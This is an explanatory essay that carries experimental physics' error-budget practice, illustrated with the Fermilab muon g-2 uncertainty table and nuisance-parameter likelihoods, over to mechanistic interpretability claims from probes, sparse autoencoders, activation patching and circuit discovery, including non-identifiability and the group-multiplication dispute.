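# Error budgets from experimental physics applied to interpretability claims

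## What an error budget is and what interpretability measures

An error budget is an itemised list of the known sources of error in a measured result, with the size of each and a combined total. Experimental physicists routinely publish one with a precision measurement. Readers can use the total to judge how far the true value might lie from the published one, and the separate entries to see where the doubt comes from. Other physicists can then check any entry they distrust.

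Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch most relevant here, tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Its results are measurements too, since a researcher applies a method to a network, obtains a number and draws a conclusion about a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem. One group scores its results by reconstruction error and another by how much of a behaviour it recovers, which makes the results hard to compare.

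### Four methods and the numbers they return

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers want to know what these numbers represent and which of them matter for a given behaviour. The examples of probing and patching below use invented figures.

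A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property of the input from a network's activations. For example, a researcher studying grammatical tense might collect 1,000 sentences, half of them in the past tense, run each through the network and save the activations at layer 10. The researcher trains a classifier on 800 of them, and it labels 180 of the other 200 correctly. The researcher then writes in the abstract that "layer 10 represents tense", but the 90% accuracy shows only that a classifier can recover tense from layer 10. It does not show that the network uses that information, and Barez and colleagues warn researchers to consider carefully what follows from the mere presence of information in a network.

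A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They hope that each feature stands for one concept. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the list of activations, each column of D is the direction of one feature, and z holds the strengths of the features, nearly all of them zero. In the standard version, training minimises

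‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The λ term penalises the summed strength of all the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher then looks at the inputs on which a feature is active and names it. An SAE returns a reconstruction error, a count of active features, and a strength for every feature on every token. Researchers use these to claim that the network has a certain concept, and that the concept is present on some tokens and absent on others. Barez and colleagues give an example where such a claim would be wrong. A feature seems to mark tokens that start with S, but it stays at zero on the token "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction and is active instead. Anyone who used the "starts with S" feature as a detector would miss that word.

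Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input and records how the output changes. Give a model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and let M be the score by which it prefers "Paris" to "Rome". On this prompt M is 4. On a prompt about the Colosseum M is −2. The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but with the activations of one component copied over from the Colosseum run, and M drops to 1. Barez and colleagues write the effect of such an intervention as

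s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S ← h̃))

where f is the model, x the input, S the component and h̃ the borrowed activation. Here the effect is 3, half of the full distance of 6 between the two prompts. The usual reading is that the component carries the location of the tower. Because the researcher has intervened on the network, this is causal evidence, which a probe does not give. But the 3 belongs to this pair of prompts. Had the borrowed activation come from a recipe, the drop might well have been a different size.

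A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. They find one by extending patching to the whole network. The ACDC algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, patching each connection between components and deleting it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The connections that remain form the circuit. ACDC needs a separate run of the network for every connection it tests. A quicker method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate all the effects together, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Circuit Tracer, a newer tool, replaces part of the network with a more readable approximation and traces the circuit through it.

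The textbook example of a circuit is in a two-layer network that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the network should predict C. One component, the previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about B. Another component, the induction head, uses this information to match the current B to the position of C, and raises the probability of C. For a larger network, the result usually comes with a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit matches the full network's behaviour. One common test is to patch everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. But the claim tends to take the form "this is how the network does it", which omits the other 20–40%.

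### Statistical and systematic uncertainty

Physicists divide measurement uncertainty into two kinds, statistical and systematic. Andrey Seryakov, a former CERN particle physicist who now studies AI behaviour independently, illustrated the difference in a 2025 post addressed to AI researchers. If somebody measures the side of a cube several times to find its volume, the readings differ a little, and this scatter gives the statistical uncertainty. The ruler itself may also be inaccurate, which adds systematic uncertainty. When Seryakov taught experimental physics, he came back from a book shop with two rulers whose centimetres had different lengths. Repeating the measurement with either one would never have exposed the problem.

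Suppose single readings of a cube's side scatter by 0.05 cm. Then 25 readings fix the average to 0.01 cm, and 2,500 fix it to 0.001 cm. But if the ruler's centimetres are 1% too long, a side of 10.1 cm reads as 10.0 after either number of readings, and the volume comes out at 1,000 cubic centimetres instead of 1,030. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a paper on validating AI methods in physics, states that statistical uncertainties typically fall as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. It attributes systematic uncertainties to imperfect models, instruments, theoretical assumptions or borrowed inputs, and notes that they do not necessarily fall with more data.

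The tense probe has both statistical and systematic errors. At 90% accuracy on 200 test sentences, the statistical uncertainty is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2 percentage points. With 20,000 sentences, it would be about 0.2. But if most of the past-tense sentences contain "yesterday" or "ago", a classifier that relies on those words can score 90% without any information about tense itself. Testing another 20,000 sentences from the same source would only measure that misleading score more precisely.

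Researchers know the direction of one such error in sparse autoencoders. The λ term penalises feature strength, so the standard SAE can underestimate the strength of a feature that is clearly present, much as a ruler with its centimetre marks too far apart underestimates length. Several newer designs avoid this shrinkage by choosing the active features in other ways.

Some sources of error can be either systematic uncertainty or scatter, depending on what a researcher counts as more data. Barez and colleagues note that when researchers train the same SAE from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. More text does not fix this. The starting point is therefore a systematic uncertainty for a researcher who has trained a single SAE, but training twenty and averaging over them turns it into scatter, which shrinks with the number of training runs.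 Barez and colleagues add that few published comparisons between SAE designs have rigorously accounted for this variation.

### The muon g-2 measurement

A muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and both behave like tiny spinning magnets. Physicists express the magnet's strength as a number, g. The simplest theory predicts that g is exactly 2, but the muon's interactions with short-lived virtual particles make it slightly larger. Experimenters report the excess as the magnetic anomaly, a = (g − 2)/2. Theorists can calculate the anomaly from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, so a firm disagreement between calculation and measurement would hint at undiscovered particles.

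*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports the last result of the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab in the United States. The same collaboration's much longer *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, gives the same value and uncertainty totals but breaks down most lines of the error budget further.

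The experiment stores muons in a ring-shaped magnet about 14 metres across. Their spins turn slightly faster than the muons go round the ring, and the difference between the two rates is a frequency, ωₐ. The muons decay into positrons, and the number of high-energy positrons rises and falls at this frequency, so 24 detectors around the inside of the ring can record it. But ωₐ also depends on the strength of the magnetic field. The collaboration therefore divides it by another frequency, ωₚ, at which protons in water precess in the same field, averaged over the places where the muons were. Two constants from other experiments complete the formula:

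a = (ωₐ / ωₚ) × (μₚ / μ_B) × (m_μ / mₑ)

Here μₚ/μ_B is the proton's magnetic moment in units of the Bohr magneton, and m_μ/mₑ is the ratio of the muon's mass to the electron's. The data from the last three running periods give 0.001165920710, with an uncertainty of 139 parts per billion (ppb). The collaboration settled on that uncertainty while a secret clock offset hid the result from the analysts. The table gives the published error budget, and its last column lists the square of each uncertainty for use in a later sum.

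| Entry | What it covers | Correction (ppb) | Uncertainty (ppb) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ωₐ, statistical | Finite number of positrons | – | 114 | 12,996 |
| ωₐ, systematic | Detector response and beam oscillations in the fit | – | 30 | 900 |
| Cₑ | Electric field acting on muons slightly off the design momentum | +347 | 27 | 729 |
| Cₚ | Up-and-down motion of the muons | +175 | 9 | 81 |
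| C_pa | Detector coverage that varies as the beam moves | −33 | 15 | 225 |
| C_dd | Longer lifetime of faster muons | +26 | 27 | 729 |
| C_ml | Muons lost from the ring | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Field, mapping and tracking | Shape of the magnetic field and its drift | – | 34 | 1,156 |
| Field, calibration | Link from the field probes to the water standard | – | 34 | 1,156 |
| B_k | Brief fields left by the magnets that steer muons into orbit | −37 | 22 | 484 |
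| B_q | Brief fields from vibrating focusing plates | −21 | 20 | 400 |
| μₚ/μ_B | Constant from other experiments | – | 4 | 16 |
| m_μ/mₑ | Constant from other experiments | – | 22 | 484 |
| Published total | | 572 | 139 | |

The two middle columns list corrections and their uncertainties. A correction is an adjustment the physicists make for a known effect. Electric fields in the ring lower the measured frequency by a calculable amount, so the collaboration adds 347 ppb to compensate. The uncertainty is the remaining doubt about the size of that shift, here 27 ppb. It remains because the shift depends on how the muons' momenta spread around the design value, which the collaboration has to reconstruct from detector data.

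A small correction can be much less certain than a large one. The correction for the longer lifetime of faster muons is 26 ppb with an uncertainty of 27 ppb, so the collaboration cannot exclude that it should be zero. The entry for lost muons has no correction but still has an uncertainty of 2 ppb. Together the corrections move the result by 572 ppb, four times the final uncertainty. (The field terms are in the denominator of the ratio, so their minus signs raise the result.) Without the corrections, the experiment would have published a precise but badly wrong number, even if it had counted its positrons perfectly.

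Some of the uncertainties come from repeated measurement and others from judgement. The B_k line includes an example of judgement. Firing the steering magnets leaves stray currents that disturb the field for a while. The collaboration measured the disturbance at a few points and used a model to estimate the rest. The physicists expected currents in both the magnet plates and the surrounding vacuum chamber, but a model with both did not agree with the measurements. A plates-only model did, and the final report does not explain why. The collaboration took the correction from the plates-only model and entered the difference between the two models as an uncertainty of 14 to 17 ppb, depending on the dataset, which is the largest contribution to the B_k line.

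### How the field probes got their calibration

To divide by ωₚ, the collaboration needs to know the magnetic field to a few tens of parts per billion, relative to the agreed standard of protons in a spherical sample of water at 25 °C. Because the physicists can't fill the ring with such samples, they transfer the calibration from the standard to the ring in steps, each with its own entry in a smaller error budget.

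The collaboration begins with a cylindrical water probe. Its readings need a correction of about 1,490 ppb, mainly because a cylinder disturbs the field differently from a sphere. That is more than two and a half times the total of the corrections in the main table, but its uncertainty is only about 8 ppb because the effect of the shape can be calculated from well-measured properties of water. The collaboration then puts this probe into the ring and swaps it, at the same spot, with each of 17 probes mounted on a trolley. The differences between their readings calibrate the trolley with an uncertainty of 16 ppb. Disturbances from the surroundings, such as the magnet's iron poles and the parked trolley, add 14 ppb. Every three to seven days, the trolley travels round the ring and maps the field at about 9,000 positions. Between trips, fixed probes above and below the muons track the field's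 drift.

Another contribution to the error budget came from a disagreement between two probes. The Fermilab physicists compared their water probe four times with one that a team at J-PARC, a Japanese accelerator laboratory, had built for its own experiments. In 2019 and 2020 the readings differed by 63 and 58 ppb, each with an uncertainty of about 17 ppb, which is too much to attribute to chance. In 2022 and 2024, after the Japanese team had improved its probe, they differed by 4 and 12 ppb, within the uncertainties. The improvement was a reason to set the early comparisons aside, but the Fermilab collaboration kept all four and widened its own uncertainty until the scatter among them was consistent with chance. This contributed 25 ppb, the largest item in the calibration, and is the main reason the uncertainty on the field rose by 10 ppb from the previous dataset, to 48 ppb.

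### Adding the entries in quadrature

Physicists combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is called addition in quadrature. Errors of 3 and 4 combine to 5 rather than 7, because independent errors sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes partly cancel. In the calibration, errors of 8.3, 14.3, 16 and 25 ppb combine to √(69 + 204 + 256 + 625), or about 34 ppb, which is the figure in the main table.

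The squares of the table's ten systematic entries, from the ωₐ systematic down to B_q, add up to 5,864, whose square root is 76.6 ppb. The published systematic total is 76 ppb, and the difference comes from rounding. The final report gives the B_q uncertainty as 19.5 ppb, where the table has 20, and with that figure the root is 76.4 ppb, which rounds to 76. The two outside constants add 500 to the sum of squares, equivalent to 22 ppb on their own. Adding the statistical term, 12,996, brings the sum to 19,360, and its square root gives an uncertainty of 139 ppb for the whole measurement.

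The final report presents the same budget slightly differently. It merges the two field entries of 34 ppb each into one of 48 ppb, their sum in quadrature, and gives the outside constants a separate subtotal.

Squaring gives the largest entries most of the weight, and the statistical uncertainty alone makes up two thirds of the sum of squares. If the collaboration had left out the 9 ppb of uncertainty from the up-and-down motion, the total would still round to 139 ppb. Four times as many muons would halve the statistical uncertainty to 57 ppb but lower the total only to 98 ppb, because the systematic uncertainties would not change. Calculations like these help physicists plan the next experiment. In the final report, Aguillard and colleagues note that the remaining systematic uncertainties are spread fairly evenly and conclude that this technique has no immediate path to another large improvement.

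The rule holds only for independent errors. If all ten systematic errors had the same sign and their full listed size, they would add up to 220 ppb instead of 76. When the collaboration merges its own datasets from different years, the counting errors are independent, but it treats the systematic errors as fully correlated because the same magnet and methods produced all the data. Merging the last three running periods with the earlier ones reduced the statistical uncertainty from 114 to 98 ppb, while the systematic uncertainty rose from 76 to 78 ppb.

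### Nuisance parameters

Quadrature is a shortcut for a more general procedure, which Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, set out for readers outside physics. It starts from the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for given values of the unknowns:

L(μ, ν) = P(x; μ, ν) × P(z; ν)

The parameter of interest, μ, is the quantity the experiment aims to measure. A nuisance parameter, ν, is an unknown that affects the data but is not of interest in itself. The main data are x, and the data z come from a separate measurement that gives information only about ν. For the cube, μ is the side length, ν is the error the ruler introduces, x is the average reading, and z is the result of checking the ruler against a trusted metal bar.

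Suppose that the reading is x = μ + ν with a statistical uncertainty σ, that the comparison with the bar gives ν = z with an uncertainty τ, and that both errors follow the usual bell curve. Apart from a constant, −2 ln L is then

(x − μ − ν)²/σ² + (z − ν)²/τ²

For each candidate value of μ, the physicist picks the ν that makes this expression smallest. Physicists call this step profiling. What remains is

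(x − z − μ)²/(σ² + τ²)

The best estimate of μ is therefore x − z, with an uncertainty of √(σ² + τ²). The two columns of the muon table correspond to the correction z and its uncertainty τ, which is added in quadrature to the statistical error σ. With a reading of 10.00 ± 0.01 cm and a ruler error of −0.10 ± 0.02 cm, the side is 10.10 ± 0.022 cm.

If nobody checks the ruler, τ has no upper limit, and the reading puts no limit on the length of the side, however small σ becomes. Forde and Paganini describe a milder form of this problem, which they expect in many machine learning experiments. Nuisance parameters make the fit more flexible, and when they are poorly constrained, many values of μ fit the data about equally well.

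Physicists have pointed out limits to this procedure. *Efficient Estimation of Unfactorizable Systematic Uncertainties* (2025) notes that the effects of two independent nuisance parameters on a detector may not be independent, so shifting both at once can give a different result from combining the two separate shifts. *VERaiPHY* adds that the uncertainties of theoretical calculations also enter the likelihood as nuisance parameters, although their distributions have no statistical interpretation. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), on faulty models in machine learning for physics, points out that errors nobody anticipated may have no nuisance parameter to cover them.

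While analysing the last dataset, the muon experiment's collaboration found three problems in its earlier results. The detectors were more sensitive to small drifts than it had assumed, stray fields were stronger away from the centre of the beam, and part of the C_dd correction had the wrong sign, a kind of mistake that no error budget allows for. All three happened to push the result in the same direction. Together they moved the result from the second and third running periods by 98 ppb, which is more than the 78 ppb that the collaboration now assigns to all the systematic errors of that result. The shift was within the total uncertainty at the time, about 200 ppb, but only because the statistical error was large.

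### Proposals to carry the practice into machine learning

Jessica Forde and Michela Paganini wrote in 2019, well before most of the interpretability methods described above existed, and had machine learning in general in view. Their complaint was that researchers tried things, reported what worked and seldom stated a hypothesis beforehand. As a remedy they proposed to treat a machine learning result the way a particle physicist treats a signal. Say that somebody invents a new component for a network and predicts that it will raise performance by a certain amount. The observed performance is then

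baseline + μ × (predicted improvement)

and the question becomes which values of μ the data allow. A value of 1 means that the component works as predicted, and 0 means that it does nothing. The nuisance parameters are everything else that moves the score, and Forde and Paganini list the dataset, the optimiser, the random initialisation and the tuning settings among them. If the predicted gain is one percentage point and those choices move the score by two points either way, an observed gain of one point gives μ = 1 ± 2, and the experiment could not have told success from failure. Forde and Paganini thought it plausible that a significant share of papers claiming record performance were in this situation. They asked reviewers to look harder at both kinds of uncertainty, and suggested a workshop that would accept studies on their design, before anyone knew the outcome.

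The paper is a position paper and contains no worked budget for a real network. It concedes that estimating nuisance parameters will involve judgement calls, and it argues that coarse, conservative estimates will do until the field agrees on procedures.

Since then, the field has taken up statistical uncertainty more readily than other kinds. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, finds that evaluation pipelines still often treat language models as deterministic even though their outputs vary from run to run. It also cites recent work that quantifies this variation. In interpretability, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats circuit discovery as an estimate with a variance and warns against relying on unstable single results.

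Seryakov presents his post as an extension of Evan Miller's paper on statistical error bars for AI evaluations, and covers the biases that those error bars leave out. He writes that physicists call the evaluation of systematic errors "an art" because it has no mathematical foundation. His procedure is to look for conditions that should not affect the result and check whether they do. If one does, the researcher can vary it, measure how far the result moves, and add that movement as a separate uncertainty (independent uncertainties combine in quadrature). Alternatively, the researcher can limit the conclusion to the conditions tested. Seryakov would always vary the wording of the prompts and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. He reports that the conclusion of his own poker experiment changed three times as he ran checks like these, and he reckons that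 they make a study take ten times as long.

A commenter asked whether machine learning already had this distinction, under the names aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data) and epistemic uncertainty (gaps in what a model has learned). Seryakov agreed that the ideas are close, but said that epistemic uncertainty concerns the model's weights and training data, while systematic uncertainty concerns the experiment someone performs on the model. He thinks research on how language models behave needs the concept of systematic uncertainty more.

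Once an error has a name and a size, the likelihood provides a mathematical foundation for carrying it through to the result, so "no mathematical foundation" goes too far. The likelihood doesn't help with listing the errors, or with deciding whether the gap between two models of stray currents is a fair size for one of them. That part is as much an art at Fermilab as Seryakov says. The two proposals fit together if his procedure supplies the entries and the likelihood combines them.

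Forde and Paganini's list of nuisance parameters raises a harder problem, because it includes choices, such as the dataset or optimiser, that have no true value for a separate measurement to find. The choice of the Colosseum as the contrast to the Eiffel Tower has none either. The ruler's error does have a true value, which a researcher can find by measuring a trusted metal bar, and so do the stray fields in the muon ring. A researcher can vary a choice and report the spread in the results, but this spread is weaker than the τ in the formula because it depends on which options the researcher picked. For such choices, Seryakov's other option, narrowing the claim to the conditions tested, is often more honest.

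## Stating which quantity the claim is about

An error is the difference between a reported value and the true one, so nobody can draw up an error budget for a claim without knowing which quantity it is about. A single sentence about a neural network can refer to several quantities.

Suppose a researcher reports that an attention head, a component of a language model that moves information between tokens, "tracks whether the subject is plural". This may mean that a probe can read the subject's number (singular or plural) from the head's output. The target quantity is then the probe's accuracy on a stated kind of sentence, which the researcher can estimate from a set of labelled sentences. Or it may mean that the head influences whether the model writes "is" or "are". The target is then the average change in that preference when the researcher replaces the head's output with its output on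 a matching singular sentence, which only an experiment like patching can measure. The claim may also be about the head's role in an algorithm, in which the head computes the subject's number and later components read it from the head's output. To support that claim, the researcher has to change the intermediate values, show that the model responds as the algorithm predicts, and rule out other algorithms that predict the same responses.

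In an invented example, the probe might be 97 ± 0.5% accurate while patching lowers the preference for "are" by only 0.2 ± 0.1 out of 5. Both measurements could be sound, because grammatical number can be easy to read from the head even if the model hardly relies on it there. Neither error bar applies to the claim about the algorithm.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual (what would have happened on this very input if something had been different). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the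 activations changes how often the model refuses, then the researcher can influence refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the influence will persist under new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

### How often claims outrun their evidence

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how researchers word their claims, in which they gave two scores to each of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. The method score was 1 for observation, such as probing, 2 for intervention, such as patching or ablation (removing a component), and 3 for tests of necessity or uniqueness. The claim score was 1 for the wording "correlates with", 2 for "mediates", and 3 for "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit". They counted a claim as stronger than its evidence if its claim score was higher than its method score.

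Of the 185 claims that could receive both scores, 99 (53.5%) were at least one rung too high. Most were one rung too high, typically a patching result written up as "the circuit". Another 23 were two rungs too high, typically a probing result written up as "encodes". The rate was about 53% both inside and outside abstracts, so lack of space in abstracts does not explain it. If the 12 claims that were too high only because of a definite article or a conventional verb are not counted as too high, the share falls to 47.0%.

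The published 95% interval, 44% to 63%, accounts for the limited sample of papers but not for errors in coding the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims, while people wrote the definitions and had 43 of the claims checked against the original papers. When the same model scored the claims again through an automated pipeline with one fixed prompt, the share fell from 53.5% to 41.9%, a systematic effect at least as large as the sampling error. Seven language models that scored the same claims agreed only moderately on the wording (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against a target of 0.6 set in advance). Higher agreement would not have ruled out coding errors, because the models learned from overlapping text and may share the same mistakes.

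The study also classifies the word "encodes" inconsistently. Its codebook puts the word on the top rung, but its checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. A probing paper that uses the word is therefore two rungs too high under the codebook but correct under the checklist. The scoring ignored hedging, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues say that the percentage measures how a reader could interpret the language, and that nobody should cite it as evidence against the findings.

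### Four failures and what an error bar can express

Careful wording removes only one kind of problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, distinguishes four failures that researchers often group together as fragility. The table gives examples of these failures for the plural head.

| Failure | Example | Can an error bar express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A new sample of sentences gives a different patching effect | Yes |
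| Misspecification | The best circuit of the permitted kind still misses 30% of the behaviour | Partly: the misfit is a number and can have an error bar |
| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits pass every test equally well | No: the honest result is a list of circuits |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The researcher cites the probe's accuracy as proof that the head computes number | No: the error bar belongs to a different quantity |

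The paper gives these a common form by treating an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. A question q might be "what does the network output if this activation is set to zero?" The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is some measure of distance between answers. The explanation is misspecified if even the smallest achievable L is large, and non-identifiable if several incompatible explanations share the smallest L. A researcher can estimate L for any one explanation and put an error bar on it. But L measures a distance between answers, so a small L with a tiny error bar is compatible with a completely wrong circuit.

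If a continuous quantity is non-identifiable, the error bar shows it. With the unchecked ruler, for example, the error bar had no upper limit. Circuits don't lie on a continuous scale, so a researcher who stops at the first circuit that fits gets no warning that others may fit too.

### A network with two sufficient pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names underspecification as one of two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification means that many models consistent with the data predict equally well, and it mainly affects probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE approximates the activations h by Dz, but (DR)(R⁻¹z) equals Dz for any invertible matrix R, so both have the same reconstruction error even though the columns of DR may be blends of the original features. The usual remedy is to narrow the class of permitted explanations, and the sparsity penalty does this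 by ruling out most blends. It does not guarantee identifiability, because several sparse solutions can still score about equally well, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

The other source is overdetermination, in which a network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods, and the paper demonstrates it with a very small network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0.

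| Circuit | Correct on ordinary inputs? | Output for X = 0 with A forced to 1 | Output for X = 0 with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | Only when X = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | – | 1 | 1 |

A alone, B alone, and the two together are all perfect circuits on ordinary inputs. Preferring small circuits makes things worse, because it discards the only complete description, which includes both nodes, and leaves A alone tied with B alone. The nodes are interchangeable, so only an arbitrary choice can break the tie. In ACDC, the pruning algorithm from the previous section, that choice would depend on which node is tested first. Suppose ACDC runs the network on input 1 and patches in values from input 0. If it tests A first, the output stays at 1 because B still carries the signal, so it deletes A and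 then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead.

The last two columns show that the remedy is to test more interventions. Here the researcher only has to patch in the opposite direction, from input 1 into input 0, which forces A to 1 while the input is 0. This changes the network's output, and the circuit with B alone fails to predict the change. Testing more interventions can rule out explanations that had fit perfectly, but it can't add new ones. In a large network, however, two pathways may duplicate each other on some inputs and differ on others, and no one knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

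### Non-identifiability in trained networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in trained networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced the network perfectly, and a single circuit often allowed several readings of which logic gate each neuron implements. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behave like the intermediate steps when their values are swapped between runs on different inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, each in several places. Such swaps had separated the circuits in the two-pathway example, but here they could not determine which algorithm the network used.

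Language models are too large for such a search, so Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, searched exhaustively within small groups of neurons. The models answered two-step questions, such as one leading from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where replacing the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. These are lower limits on the number of alternatives, because the search covered only the chosen neurons.

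In another of Yavuz's experiments, the quantity measured does not match the claim it seems to support. Setting 12 neurons of a smaller model to zero cut its preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons carry a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any of these questions, so the 27% measures dependence on that signal and is not evidence that the neurons hold information about a particular city.

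How much alternative circuits matter depends on whether they perform the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different components were functionally interchangeable in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. In that case, a researcher could make the claim about the shared function and treat the choice of components as a detail. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also measured function but found that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. Circuits that differ in function make at least some different predictions, so further tests may eliminate some of them.

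### The dispute over group multiplication

The best-known disagreement of this kind concerns a toy problem. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement and then another has the same effect as a single rearrangement, called their product. The 120 rearrangements form a group under this product. Several teams have trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the product ab from two rearrangements, a and b.

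*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concludes that the network multiplies matrices. Each rearrangement a has a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. Traces from just two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. The paper also reports finding the matrices in the weights and activations, and shows that removing them destroyed performance.

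Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron sorts rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that send object 1 to position 5. A neuron fires only when the product is outside a certain class, and together the neurons identify the answer by elimination. Across 228 networks, more than 99.2% of neurons showed at least some of this sorting. They proved that counting shared cosets also makes the output scores correlate with the traces, so this correlation, which was part of the evidence for matrix multiplication, fits both accounts. They found no sign of matrix multiplication itself, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

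Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons. A neuron's weights have both properties exactly when they come from a set of vectors that the matrices rearrange among themselves. For five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Neither team had fully explained how the neurons combine, and Wu and colleagues gave a formula for this. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' causal interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true. The effects were in the same direction as before, so the interventions had been weak evidence for cosets.

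To test their own account, Wu and colleagues built an idealised version of each network that follows the formula exactly. They calculated the right answer's lead over its rivals in the ideal network, and an upper bound on how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the lead exceeds that bound, the real network must be right. This guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and inspection showed that many of those departed from the formula. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, but Wu and colleagues caution that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the bounds may be too loose.

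Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the episode to argue for auditing standards and note that both original papers had passed peer review. Error bars would not have exposed the conflict. The 84.8% and the 99.2% can both be correct because they measure different properties of the same networks, and the teams disagreed about the algorithm, which neither number measures. The disagreement is also less settled than later summaries suggest. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the two accounts as unified, but Wu and colleagues call their work a step towards unifying them and claim to understand only about half of their networks.

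### Stating a precision

Wu and colleagues could tolerate a mismatch between the ideal and the real network because they knew how large it was allowed to be. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in the essay "Dmitry's Koan" that any explanation of a network holds only at a stated precision. The two-pathway network shows why this matters for identifiability. Suppose node B fails to copy the input in 1% of the cases where B should be 1. If the researcher accepts errors of up to 2%, B alone is still a good explanation. If the limit is 0.1%, B alone is wrong, but A alone is still a good explanation.

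A claim about precision also has to state which quantity it applies to. The two families of traces in Chughtai and colleagues' network left about 15% of the variance in the output scores unexplained, but removing that 15% did not change the network's loss (the measure of error used in training). The explanation is therefore a rough account of the scores, though it accounts for performance very well.

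### Fixed targets and useful models

In physics, shared theory usually defines the target quantity. The muon's magnetic anomaly has the same definition in every laboratory, so physicists who disagree about its value are still talking about the same quantity. But the supporting definitions have to be very specific. If the standard for the magnetic field did not specify a spherical water sample, laboratories that used spheres would disagree with those that used cylinders by several times the muon experiment's final uncertainty.

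In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that interpretability researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any activation at will. But researchers have no agreed target. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a target does exist, because a network's learned internal structure amounts to an explanation of its behaviour. On their account, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's at each layer, so matching outputs are not enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not rule this out, but replies that anyone who wants the true algorithm still needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

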